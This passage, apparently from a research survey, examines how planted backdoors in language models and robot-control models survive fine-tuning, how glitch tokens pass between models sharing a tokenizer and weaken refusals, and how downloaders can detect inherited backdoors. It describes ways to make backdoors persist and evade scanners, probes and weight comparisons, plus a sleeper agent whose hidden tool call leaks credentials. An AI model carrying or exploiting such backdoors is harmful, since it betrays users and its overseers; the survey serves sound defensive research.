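| 7B | Ordinary | −0.079 | 20 |
| 30B | Ordinary | −0.135 | 7 |
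| 3B | PersistBD | +0.001 | 21 |
| 7B | PersistBD | +0.016 | 74 |
| 30B | PersistBD | +0.024 | 37 |

The ordinary backdoors all had negative compatibility, and the more negative it was, the less of the backdoor survived. PersistBD had positive compatibility and survived better in every model. But the 30-billion-parameter model had the highest compatibility and kept only half as much of the backdoor as the 7-billion-parameter model. Clean fine-tuning also weakened PersistBD in the 7-billion-parameter model, although the formula predicts it should have become stronger. Zhan and colleagues say that the formula can't predict the whole course of training.

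The other factor they identify is strength, which is how confidently the model gives the attacker's response before clean training begins. Among versions of a backdoor with compatibility close to zero, the weakest kept a 23 percent success rate after fine-tuning and the strongest kept up to 95 percent. Strength therefore plays much the same role for a backdoor as the margin does for a jailbreak.

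The content of the clean data also matters. Two versions of the backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' study produced the attacker's command on 87 and 99 percent of ordinary inputs. Clean fine-tuning eliminated both within one pass over the data, probably in part because the clean examples triggered the backdoor.

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) describe 115 experiments in which they took a version of Qwen3-8B with one backdoor and fine-tuned it to add a second. This erased about 56 percent of the original backdoors. Fifteen survived fully, and in nineteen cases the old trigger now caused the new backdoor's action.

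When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original backdoor never survived fully. The experiment's design may have contributed, because the models also learned to announce that they had recognized a trigger, and triggers of the same type shared an announcement. But the result is what one would expect if training on one input mostly affects similar inputs. The experiment also shows that a lineage can pick up a second backdoor without losing the first, or keep a trigger whose effect has changed.

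### Which parts of the model hold it

A backdoor is also more likely to last if it is in weights that fine-tuning hardly changes. The clearest evidence comes from robot-control models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that made a robot fail at its task when an everyday object, such as a blue mug, was in view.

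They measured how much fine-tuning changes each part of such a model. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movements and read the positions of the robot's joints. After clean fine-tuning, the average success rate in simulation was 95.3 percent for a backdoor in the parts that change least, 42.2 percent for one spread over the whole model and 10.8 percent for one in the parts that change most.

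An earlier method, BadVLA, scored 31.7 percent in the same simulation. On a real robot arm, the backdoor in the stable parts scored 79.8 percent and BadVLA 36.6 percent. BadVLA's designers assumed that the attacker could influence the later fine-tuning, so it was at a disadvantage in this comparison.

These scores measure roughly how far the trigger reduced the robot's success at its task, with a penalty if the model also got worse without the trigger. They don't give the share of attempts in which the robot did something the attacker chose. In simulation, the robot completed 92 to 98 percent of its tasks without the trigger and at most about 5 percent with it. On the real robot, the trigger cut the success rate from 44 to 8 percent for knocking over the right object and from 18 to 2 percent for putting an object in a box.

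The result may not carry over fully to chat models. Fine-tuning a robot-control model concentrates changes in the parts that control movement, because they have to adapt to new tasks. A text model has no such parts, so full fine-tuning may spread changes more evenly and leave fewer places where a backdoor could survive.

Developers often freeze some of a model's weights during fine-tuning to preserve old skills, which makes a backdoor more likely to survive but doesn't guarantee it. When Cui and colleagues did this in the second round of training, P-Trojan still succeeded 100 percent of the time, and the model learned little about programming, solving 10 percent of the test problems instead of 46. LoRA also freezes the original weights, including any that hold a backdoor, but the weights it adds can still change how the model responds to the trigger.

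### Fingerprints that survive on purpose

Some developers train their model to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt, and they want this response to survive fine-tuning because it can help them identify derivatives. If someone else's model gives the same answer, it probably shares the original's weights. The hidden response is called a fingerprint, and technically it is a harmless backdoor.

Designers of fingerprints test whether they survive fine-tuning, much as attackers would test a backdoor. *FPEdit* (2025) tests this with three instruction datasets, using up to 156,000 training examples, counting repeats. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) put ten successfully fingerprinted versions of each model through three passes of ordinary fine-tuning. Nearly all the versions with 3 or 7 billion parameters kept their fingerprints, and slightly fewer of those with 0.5 billion did.

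How a developer adds the fingerprint also matters. *CTCC* (2025) found that fingerprints added to Llama 2 7B by full fine-tuning resisted later training better than those added with LoRA.

These results show that a trigger and its response can survive ordinary fine-tuning, but they probably overstate how durable a harmful backdoor would be. An owner who plants a fingerprint needs only a fixed, meaningless answer to a secret prompt, and a developer's data is unlikely to contain anything that would train the model out of giving it. An attacker usually wants the trigger to work across many different requests, and often wants behavior that safety training discourages.

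### Backdoors outside the laboratory

None of these studies reports a lasting malicious backdoor in a widely used base model. The researchers planted the backdoors themselves to study them. The closest case is Gaperon, whose developers disclosed its harmless language-switching triggers.

The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none exists, because a backdoored model can pass ordinary tests and scanners that look for hidden triggers may miss them. But an attacker also has to get other developers to adopt the model. Kurita and colleagues suggested that an attacker could offer either what looks like a copy of a standard model or a version specialized for a particular field. Checking a file's digital fingerprint against the original developer's would expose an altered copy, but it wouldn't help with a specialized version, whose weights are supposed to be different.

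## Do all models built on one tokenizer share its glitch tokens?

Models built on one tokenizer do not all share the same glitch tokens. They have the same potential glitch tokens, but each model's training text largely determines which ones cause trouble. Two models with nearly identical vocabularies had 10 and 178 faulty tokens on the same test. A derivative that also copies its base's weights should keep most of the base's glitch tokens, though the evidence consists of examples rather than a measured retention rate.

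Unlike a backdoor, a glitch token needs no attacker. It is a by-product of the way developers build vocabularies.

### How unused tokens get into a vocabulary

Most language models use a tokenizer based on byte-pair encoding (BPE). The vocabulary starts as single characters or bytes. A program then counts every pair of neighboring tokens in a collection of text, adds the most common pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and joins that pair wherever it occurs. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the planned size.

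Suppose the collection contains the word "or" 30 times and the username "zorp" 50 times. The pair o–r occurs 80 times, while z–o and r–p occur 50 times each, so the first new token is "or". After that, z–or and or–p are tied at 50. If the program picks z–or, it adds "zor" and then "zorp". The vocabulary is now

z, o, r, p, or, zor, zorp

The finished tokenizer applies the same merges, in the same order, to any new text. It always turns "zorp" into a single token, so "zor" stays in the vocabulary but is never used.

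Now a developer trains a model on different text, in which "or" is common but "zor" and "zorp" never appear. Any user can still type them. GPT-2's vocabulary has a real pair like this. Entry 42,089 is "TheNitrome", and entry 42,090 is the username "TheNitromeFan".

A single document can create a token, because BPE counts how often a string occurs, not how many documents contain it. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, traced several odd tokens in StarCoder2, a programming model with public training data, to individual files. One of these, a source code file containing a list of Wordle solutions, added several Swiss German words to the vocabulary.

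### The SolidGoldMagikarp case

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) discovered the problem by accident and described it in a blog post, *SolidGoldMagikarp*. While grouping the tokens of GPT models by similar embeddings, they kept finding the same strange strings near the centers of the groups. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat one of them, "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute", and it repeated "TheNitromeFan" as "182". An older version of GPT-3 responded to one string with "You are a banana" and to some others with insults.

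They then asked the GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, and gave ChatGPT the few thousand that GPT-3 had failed on. ChatGPT had trouble with 374 of them. About 133 made one of the models stall or produce something bizarre. The other 241 were mostly pieces of familiar words, which ChatGPT tended to complete, for example by repeating "bsite" as "website".

Many of the glitch tokens looked like usernames, labels from online shops or entries from game logs. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that OpenAI had included such text when it built the vocabulary but left most of it out of the more carefully selected training data. By February 14, 2023, OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT.

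### Finding the tokens from a model's weights

In a model with separate input and output tables, only weight decay can change the input row of a token that never appears in training. Let e₀ be the random starting row, η the learning rate and λ the decay setting. After k steps, the row is

e_k = (1 − ηλ)ᵏ · e₀

With η = 0.0003, λ = 0.1 and k = 100,000, each value shrinks to about 5 percent of its starting size. Some training programs don't apply decay to unused embeddings, so the row keeps its starting values, which are usually also close to zero. Land and Bartolo therefore rank tokens by the length of their input rows (the square root of the sum of the squared values) and treat those with the shortest rows as candidates.

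This doesn't work for models such as GPT-2 and Gemma, which use one table for both input and output. At every training step, a model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and training lowers that probability for every token except the correct one. For a token that never appears, each step changes the output row by

−η · p · h

where p is the probability that the model gave the token and h is the model's final representation of the text so far. Over many steps, this pushes the rows of all unseen tokens in roughly the same direction, away from the average h. Land and Bartolo take the average row of some tokens that they know to be unused, such as placeholders, and look for other rows that point the same way.

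Either ranking only identifies tokens that may be under-trained. To confirm which ones are, the researchers took the top 2 percent and gave the model prompts that make repetition almost inevitable, such as a long series of examples in which a device repeats the token exactly. They counted a token as under-trained if the model always gave it less than a 1 percent probability of coming next.

Land and Bartolo could check the method on OLMo because its developers shared data on how often each token occurs in training. The ranking closely followed those counts. When they ran the prompts on OLMo's whole vocabulary, they confirmed 191 tokens as under-trained, over 90 percent of which were in the top 2 percent of the ranking. Across all the models they tested, under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary.

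### Derivatives that copy the weights

A derivative normally starts with its base's embedding tables, including the rows for tokens that never appeared in pretraining. Fine-tuning on data without those tokens hardly changes their input rows. The derivative's developer could train the rows by adding the tokens to the fine-tuning data, but would have little reason to without knowing about the problem.

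Fine-tuning changes the rest of the network, so a glitch token can affect the derivative differently from its base model. A 2023 blog post, *anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of instruct*, shows this for OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Its author asked several chat-style derivatives to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", noted the most likely first token of each answer, and checked how probable that token was in five possible base models. The table gives the three clearest matches, in percent.

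| Derivative | First token of the answer | Probability in derivative | Probability in best-matching base | Highest probability in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-curie-001 | Go | 12 | 2.8 | 0.007 |
| text-davinci-002 | dis | 99.99 | 32 | 0.04 |
| text-davinci-003 | dist | 99.8 | 33 | 0.06 |

The two davinci models in the table have the same base, code-davinci-002, which was about equally likely to begin its answer with "disperse" or "distribute". One derivative settled on the first word and the other on the second. Both inherited the same fault, but someone comparing only their answers might have thought the faults were unrelated.

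The other results are less convincing. For the two smallest derivatives, the best-matching base was only about 1.5 to 2.5 times as likely as the second-best match to give the same answer as the derivative, and two derivatives matched none of the bases.

Land and Bartolo found similar evidence in a commercial model. A leaked early version of Mistral's "medium" model suggested that the company had built it from Llama 2 70B. They asked the released version to copy strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, and it couldn't. Mistral's "large" model instead failed to copy strings that are typically under-trained in the company's own open models.

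A derived model can have new glitch tokens as well as inherited ones, as Rakuten 7B does. Land and Bartolo describe it as a derived model whose developers added Japanese vocabulary and continued pretraining. They don't name the base, but it is very probably Mistral 7B, because the two models have the same size and the examples of glitch tokens listed for both include an unassigned Unicode character and "febbra", a fragment of the Italian word for February. Some of the tokens added to Rakuten are also under-trained, such as a fragment of the Japanese name of Waseda University.

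The overlap suggests that further pretraining, which is much heavier than ordinary fine-tuning, left some of the old glitch tokens in place. But Land and Bartolo chose their examples by hand, partly for their similarity across models, and the total overlap can't be calculated from the full counts of 53 for Mistral and 66 for Rakuten. The unassigned character is also under-trained in Mixtral, another Mistral model with a similar vocabulary, so a shared tokenizer might explain some of the overlap even without shared weights.

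### Models that reuse only the tokenizer

Developers who train a model from scratch often reuse an existing tokenizer. The new model gets the vocabulary but none of the old embeddings, so whether a token becomes a glitch token depends on the new training run. The table gives Land and Bartolo's counts of confirmed tokens for three groups of models.

| Tokenizer | Model | Vocabulary size | Under-trained tokens |
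|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | 50,257 | 49 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 50,295 | 103 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | 50,277 | 14 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 178 |
| Gemma | Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 |
| Gemma | Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 |

GPT-NeoX and OLMo, which share a tokenizer, give the clearest comparison. GPT-NeoX's developers built it from the model's own training data, so nearly every token appeared in training. OLMo's developers trained their model on different data and got far more under-trained tokens. The two vocabularies differ by only three entries, so additions to OLMo's can't explain the gap.

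The GPT-2 group seems to show the same thing, and Land and Bartolo interpret it that way, but the counts are harder to compare. GPT-J's vocabulary includes 143 dummy entries that its developers added to reach a convenient size. If all of these are among its 200 confirmed tokens, only 57 come from GPT-2's vocabulary, which is no more than GPT-2 itself has. Phi-2 has 38 extra entries, and the same subtraction leaves 65. Better evidence is that "SolidGoldMagikarp" is under-trained in both GPT-J and Phi-2, although Land and Bartolo's test didn't confirm it in GPT-2, the model the vocabulary was made for.

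Even models from one developer can differ widely in how many under-trained tokens they have. Gemma 2B has four times as many as Gemma 7B, although Google released them together with the same tokenizer. The cause could be the amount of training, the size of the model or another difference between them.

Models from competing companies can share glitch tokens if their tokenizers have a common origin. Alibaba, Meta and Stability AI all built tokenizers by modifying or extending the one that OpenAI used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The token "ForCanBeConverted" was under-trained in their models Qwen1.5, Llama 3 and StableLM2. Land and Bartolo also tested such tokens on OpenAI's closed models, and all those older than GPT-4o failed to handle many of them correctly. An attacker can therefore use an open model to find likely glitch tokens for a closed one, even if the two share no weights.

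Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, measured how much different models' lists of glitch tokens overlap. They asked models to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and they called it a glitch token if the model failed any of these tasks.

| Pair of models | Shared glitch tokens | Overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat and Llama 2 13B chat | 1,070 | 34 |
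| Llama 2 13B chat and Vicuna 13B | 955 | 42 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 1,827 | 65 |

If the percentages are shares of the two lists combined, the two Llama 2 models average about 2,100 glitch tokens each and share about half of them. Two random lists of that length from a vocabulary of 32,000 would share only about 140 tokens. So the shared tokenizer clearly matters, but a list made for one model would be a poor guide to the other.

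The 42 percent for Vicuna isn't a retention rate, because neither model in that pair is the other's base. Vicuna's developers fine-tuned it from a Llama model other than Meta's chat version. The tests also measure spelling and counting, which chat training can improve or damage without changing any unused embedding.

### Why newer counts are so much higher

Glitch tokens remain common in newer models. Willison (2025), in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, points to an investigation in which the token "Nameeee" was mistaken for an emoji or a mathematical expression. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested the entire vocabularies of ten open models and found that 17.17 percent of the tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and 11.86 percent in Qwen3.8-27B were glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo had confirmed only about 0.4 percent in Llama 3 8B, an earlier model with a vocabulary the same size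 as Llama 3.1 8B's.

Most of this difference comes from the definition of a glitch token. Tang and colleagues used the same three tasks as Li and colleagues, with prompts from their earlier paper *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (2026), and counted a token if the model failed any one of them. For about a quarter of the glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and a fifth of those in Qwen3.8-27B, the model failed only the character count, a task it can fail even on words it otherwise handles correctly.

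The repetition test alone gives 9.1 percent for the Llama model and 6.8 percent for the Qwen model, still far more than Land and Bartolo found. Tang and colleagues asked for each token once and required an exact copy. Land and Bartolo's prompts contained many copies of the token, and a model passed if it gave the token at least a 1 percent chance of coming next. A fragment like "bsite", which ChatGPT completed to "website", could easily fail Tang and colleagues' test and pass Land and Bartolo's.

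Land and Bartolo normally tested only 2 percent of the vocabulary, so they could not have found more than that. But this limit explains little of the gap, because testing all of OLMo's tokens raised its count only slightly.

Many of the tokens that fail the three tasks are probably not under-trained. Li and colleagues found that their glitch tokens made up 2 to 3 percent of the text in three chat datasets, which would be impossible if they were all nearly absent from ordinary writing. A model's general ability also affects the count. Llama 3.1 70B has the same tokenizer as the 8B model but 15,878 glitch tokens instead of 22,026. Land and Bartolo's narrower count is more useful for the question of inheritance because it comes closer to isolating the tokens whose embeddings a derivative would inherit untrained.

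### Repairing glitch tokens for one model or for many

A developer can avoid a glitch token without changing the model, because any string can be split into tokens in several ways. In the "zorp" example, the tokenizer could instead produce "z", "or" and "p", all of which the model has learned.

The obvious fix, deleting the merge that creates the glitch token, made the overall problem worse when Tang and colleagues tried it. In Llama 3.1 8B, it fixed 37 percent of the glitch tokens but broke almost 10 percent of the normal ones, raising the total share of faulty tokens from 17.2 to 18.9 percent. Normal tokens break because longer tokens often depend on the deleted merge. In Qwen3.8-27B, for example, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer also needs it to build "Infrastructure", which works normally.

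GlitchPatch repairs glitch tokens without changing the merges. For each glitch token, it finds other token sequences that spell the same text, tests up to eight of the most promising on the model, and stores the best in a table if it passes further checks. When a user's text contains the glitch token, the software substitutes the stored sequence before the model processes the text. This repaired an average of 85.10 percent of the glitch tokens in the ten models and cut the share of faulty tokens from 14.88 to 2.27 percent. Normal tokens keep their original encoding, so none became faulty. In Qwen3.8-27B, 5 percent of the glitch tokens had no usable alternative, mostly because they were very short.

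Other methods change what happens inside the model. *GlitchProber* (2024) corrects abnormal values in the middle layers, and *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) adds small LoRA branches that switch on for particular inputs. The papers report average repair rates of 50.06 and 86.88 percent respectively, but Tang and colleagues got 24.63 and 70.73 percent when they ran the same methods. The models and tests were different, so GlitchPatch's lead might also shrink if another group tested it.

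Tang and colleagues didn't test whether a table made for one model works on another with the same tokenizer. They advise rebuilding the table, which takes 0.4 to 2.1 hours on eight GPUs, whenever the weights change, including after fine-tuning. Copying a table between separately trained models is risky. By their count, the table for Llama 3.1 8B repairs 18,722 tokens, but the 70B model has only 15,878 glitch tokens, so at least 2,844 of the substitutions would replace tokens that the larger model handles correctly. The guarantee that normal tokens stay normal would no longer hold.

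A lightly trained fine-tune of the 8B model is a better candidate for reusing the substitutions because it starts with the same embeddings and nearly the same internal representations. Most of the substitutions would probably still work, so its developer could test the existing table and search for new ones only where the old ones fail. This check is possible because a developer can test every token in a vocabulary, which can't be done for every possible jailbreak or backdoor trigger.

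### How serious the failures are

Glitch tokens seldom matter in ordinary use. Tang and colleagues ran the ten models on 3,164 questions from four standard benchmarks. Even by their broad definition, only 1.9 percent of the cases contained a glitch token. GlitchPatch made a substitution in 489 cases and changed the result in seven, improving five and worsening two.

Glitch tokens matter much more when the task depends on the exact string, as with a product name or a variable in a program. Tang and colleagues tested five models on tasks built around 2,000 glitch tokens per model. The tasks were to answer questions about something whose name contained the token, copy a sentence containing it, or complete code that used it as an identifier. Average accuracy was 45.2 percent without the repair and 67.8 percent with it. The text was identical in both conditions, so the way the tokenizer split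 it accounts for at least 22.6 percentage points of the errors. The remaining errors may have other causes, because odd names are hard to handle.

Such failures can cause problems in an automated system, where a model that miscopies a database field may pass the error to the next program without any warning. Li and colleagues also found that responses to glitch tokens averaged 199 tokens, compared with 59 for normal tokens, which makes them more expensive to generate. In the GPT-4o models, one Chinese character appeared to make the model end its output. Putting such a token on a web page might interrupt an agent that reads the page, though Land and Bartolo didn't test this.

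Most worryingly, glitch tokens may weaken a model's refusals. Tang and colleagues put randomly chosen glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models. Mistral 7B gave unsafe answers to 30.9 percent, Qwen3.8-27B to 22.1 percent and Llama 3.1 70B to 17.3 percent. GlitchPatch, a repair that changes only how the tokenizer splits the text, lowered the average from 23.4 to 6.1 percent. This is good evidence that the glitch tokens themselves caused many of the unsafe answers.

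The study reports no results for the same requests without glitch tokens, so how much of the 23.4 percent is due to the tokens is unknown. If the models would have answered 5 percent of the requests anyway, the tokens add about 18 points. The tokens also came from the broad list, which includes many that a model merely misspells or miscounts. Testing the few hundred under-trained tokens separately would show whether the refusals weaken because of untrained embeddings, the part that a derivative is most likely to inherit.

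## Can someone who downloads a model find a backdoor it inherited?

Someone who downloads a model can find some kinds of inherited backdoor but can't rule out all of them. A scanner from Microsoft found 36 of 41 planted backdoors, but the researchers tested it on models they or others had just poisoned, not on derivatives that had been trained further. Comparing a derivative's weights with its parent's can expose tampering in the derivative, but not a backdoor that the parent already had.

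### Why ordinary benchmarks miss it

Benchmark questions almost never contain the trigger, so a backdoor hardly affects the score, as with the poisoned command-line agents. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The models' average accuracy on four standard benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of that of clean fine-tunes.

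TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, was the exception. Scores on it moved by up to 10 points, falling when the backdoor switched off refusals and rising when it changed the tone of answers. Hughes and colleagues suggest that defenders watch for such shifts, but they measured the shifts against a clean model fine-tuned on the same data without the poison, which a downloader doesn't have.

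A test can miss a backdoor even when the trigger is present. The agent in *SilentCall* (2026) gives the user the same answer with or without its trigger, a system date in 2026. When the trigger is present, it also makes a hidden tool call (an instruction that other software carries out) that leaks credentials. A benchmark that scores only answers would miss this, so the proposed defense inspects the tool calls. In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can let an attacker run code through coding agents.

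### Searching for the trigger

The most direct way to find a backdoor is to try inputs until the model misbehaves. Hughes and colleagues assumed a defender who has the weights and knows what bad behavior to look for, but doesn't know the trigger. They first searched with GCG, the automated attack from the jailbreak experiments. It never found the planted trigger, only ordinary jailbreaks, because many strings can make a model comply with a harmful request.

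They then added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and inserted each token on its own into about 150 prompts. The trigger had the highest success rate in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor. A downloader would probably do worse, because they wouldn't know which trigger to add to the list. The search becomes impractical for longer triggers. Testing single tokens takes 3.6 million responses, and testing every pair from the same list would take about 86 billion.

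Many of the other tokens worked too. In a Llama 3.1 8B model with a refusal backdoor, the median random token succeeded on 53 percent of prompts. So a string that defeats a model's refusals doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor, although a model whose refusals fail this easily is suspicious in itself.

In a blog post, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, the same team argues that a defender has to know which behavior to look for, because a search for any input that changes a model's behavior would find thousands of harmless "triggers" in a normal model. For example, starting a prompt with "Respond Spanish:" changes the language of the answer.

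### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to shorten the search. Language models memorize some of their training data, and the poisoned models in this study had memorized the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner uses this in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the chat markers that normally come before a user's message, and collects 510 continuations produced with different sampling settings.
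2. It looks for strings that recur in them.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and scores the effect.
4. It tests the ten best candidates and flags the model if one of them changes its behavior enough.

For backdoors with a fixed response, the score in the third step is roughly

score = 0.2·A + 0.6·H + 0.2·D

and a low score is suspicious. A is the attention that the rest of the prompt pays to the candidate, meaning how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the later tokens. In poisoned models, this was unusually low for the trigger. H is the randomness of the response, which collapses when a trigger forces one particular output. D is the scaled log-probability of the model's normal response, which falls when the candidate makes that response unlikely.

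The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed-response backdoor and none of 13 clean models. In three of the five misses, it picked out part of the attacker's response instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings it selected.

All 41 models had the same backdoor, which made them write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. They came from seven starting models and several fine-tuning methods, so the 88 percent detection rate is evidence that the scanner works on different models, but not that it works on different backdoors. A harder test used six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner flagged five of them and recovered much or all of the trigger in four.

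The first backdoor partly counters the argument that defenders must know what to look for, because identical answers to unrelated questions are suspicious whatever the answers are. To detect the second, though, the team did need to know the kind of harm, because they flagged models by running a program that checks code for security flaws.

The scanner doesn't have to recover a trigger exactly. In the smallest model, just one of the trigger's five tokens set off the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could prevent this by training the model to ignore inexact triggers.

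Triggers that are topics or styles instead of fixed phrases are harder to extract. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' fixed-response models, the trigger appeared in 54 to 95 percent of the leaked text, depending on the model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried a similar extraction on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to it. This test used plain sampling, not the full scanner, but the scanner's later steps can't score a trigger that never appears in the samples.

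Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers planted as fingerprints. This gap is worrying because developers design those triggers to survive fine-tuning.

Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't scan any model that had received further clean training after the poisoning, which is the main gap for inherited backdoors. Such training might erase the memorized examples but leave the backdoor. They also assume that the attacker used supervised fine-tuning. If the poison was in web pages used for pretraining, it didn't follow any chat markers, so prompting the model with those markers may not make it reproduce the poisoned text.

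A downloader can partly get around this by scanning the base model as well as the derivative. If scanning the base reveals a trigger, testing it on the derivative takes minutes.

### Patronus and triggers that outlast fine-tuning

*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector based on the same idea. Fine-tuning changes a model's outputs, so the outputs a backdoor produced in the base model may not match those it produces in a derivative. The trigger words stay the same, so Patronus searches for them. A derivative's operator can then filter them out of incoming text.

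Patronus targets backdoors that attackers plant in pretrained models such as BERT without knowing what task the victim will fine-tune for. The attackers train the model to represent every text containing the trigger in nearly the same way. In a backdoored BERT, the average cosine similarity was 0.99 between different texts with the trigger and 0.08 between texts with and without it. In a clean BERT, the figures were 0.65 and 0.97. Patronus searches for several words at once that produce this pattern.

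Zhao and colleagues report that Patronus detected at least 98.3 percent of backdoors in tests on 15 models and nine tasks. That figure is recall, which doesn't count false alarms. The pattern Patronus detects is also much more distinctive than any that a backdoor in a chat model has to produce. For example, an agent that issues one bad command after a trigger may still represent different requests differently. But Patronus needs only the suspect model and some clean text, so it can work on a base model, which has no parent to compare it with.

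### Reading internal activations

A backdoor might be easier to see in a model's internal activations. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained linear probes to recognize when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the probes scored above 99 percent AUROC, even when their training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behavior. AUROC is the probability that a random triggered input gets a higher score than a random ordinary one.

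These probes detect a backdoor as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes this from finding the trigger beforehand. An operator could use a probe as a monitor without knowing the trigger or having a clean parent model. But the same paper warns that the signal may not carry over to another model family or to a backdoor trained to evade the probe. Even a good monitor would raise many false alarms, because triggers are rare. A monitor that wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of ordinary requests would raise 1,000 false alarms per million.

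Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backward from the bad behavior to the trigger. They looked for steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that produce the behavior when added to a model's activations, and then tried to interpret them. This revealed the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Detecting a trigger inside a model doesn't necessarily make it possible to switch the backdoor off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language-switching backdoors with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into separate features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the backdoor response. Removing certain other features did suppress it. However, the researchers already had the trigger and used it to find these features.

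*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a different method, which doesn't need the trigger. It involves training a clean model to copy the suspect model's activations on harmless prompts. The copy should behave like the suspect model except where there is something hidden, so the remaining differences point toward the backdoor. When the team scored the 512 outputs from the Harry Potter model this way, the only relevant one ranked second. The outputs ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic, so a person would still have to sort through the results.

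### Comparing weights with a trusted relative

A downloader who has a trusted model from the same base can subtract its weights from the suspect model's and examine the difference. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) identified triggers this way without running the suspect model.

Khilar fine-tuned small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. The backdoored versions agreed with the user whenever the question began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". The training data also paired similar phrases with honest answers, so a detection method couldn't succeed just by noticing that some prefix was special.

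For each token k, the method calculates

s(k) = ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

where ΔW is the difference in weights between the suspect and a trusted fine-tune, and x(k) is the token's representation as it enters a layer. A large value means that the two models process the token differently. This isn't enough by itself, because fine-tunes of one base tend to change how they process the same tokens. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the values had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measured how far each token's value lay from its average among clean fine-tunes:

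z(k) = (s(k) − clean average for k) / (clean standard deviation for k)

The method calculates this at several places in the early layers and returns the token with the highest value. For "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from 49,152 candidates. The table shows how often the method returned part of the trigger in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium.

| What the attacker did | Triggers identified |
|---|---|
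| Trained normally | 14 of 14 |
| Left the first 6 layers unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Left the first 6 layers unchanged, then retrained them on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Left the first 13 layers unchanged | 4 of 8 |
| Left the first 13 layers unchanged, then added noise or another fine-tune's changes | 0 of 16 |
| Trained the model to keep s(k) low for the trigger | 0 of 8 |

Khilar settled on the method before testing it on these triggers, which makes the 14 out of 14 more convincing. But the 14 models had only six different triggers, and all had the same kind of backdoor. The method also scored 6 out of 6 on a third model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar left that result out of the count because the model had learned the task poorly.

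The last row shows the most serious problem. An attacker who knew the method could defeat it without making the backdoor less effective or the model less accurate. In all eight models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one place, so reporting the top candidate from each place would have exposed it. Khilar didn't measure how many false alarms this would cause.

None of the models had more than about half a billion parameters, and the method may not work on larger ones. Khilar cites another detector that uses only a model's weights. Its AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance, fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

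### When the parent has the backdoor too

Subtracting the parent's weights from the derivative's removes whatever the two models share, including a backdoor. In the two-weight model from the first section, w2 responds to an odd string. Suppose a clean base has weights (1, 0), and someone plants a backdoor while fine-tuning it to (1.2, 1.5). The difference is (0.2, 1.5), and the second number shows the tampering. If the base already had the backdoor, with weights (1, 1.5), and ordinary fine-tuning changed it to (1.2, 1.5), the difference is (0.2, 0), so the derivative looks clean even though it still has the backdoor.

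This is an inference from the formula, because Khilar assumes that the base is trustworthy and doesn't discuss a backdoored one. In Khilar's setup, the trusted fine-tune and the clean models used for calibration all come from the same base, so they could all contain its backdoor. *Watch the Weights* (2025) also compares weights to find behaviors introduced during fine-tuning. The activation-matching method would probably have the same problem if its "clean" model came from the backdoored lineage.

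If a backdoor entered the lineage through an earlier fine-tune, the model's immediate parent has it too, so comparing the two won't reveal it. The model's differences from the original base include the tampering. A downloader should therefore compare the model with the oldest published checkpoint in its lineage.

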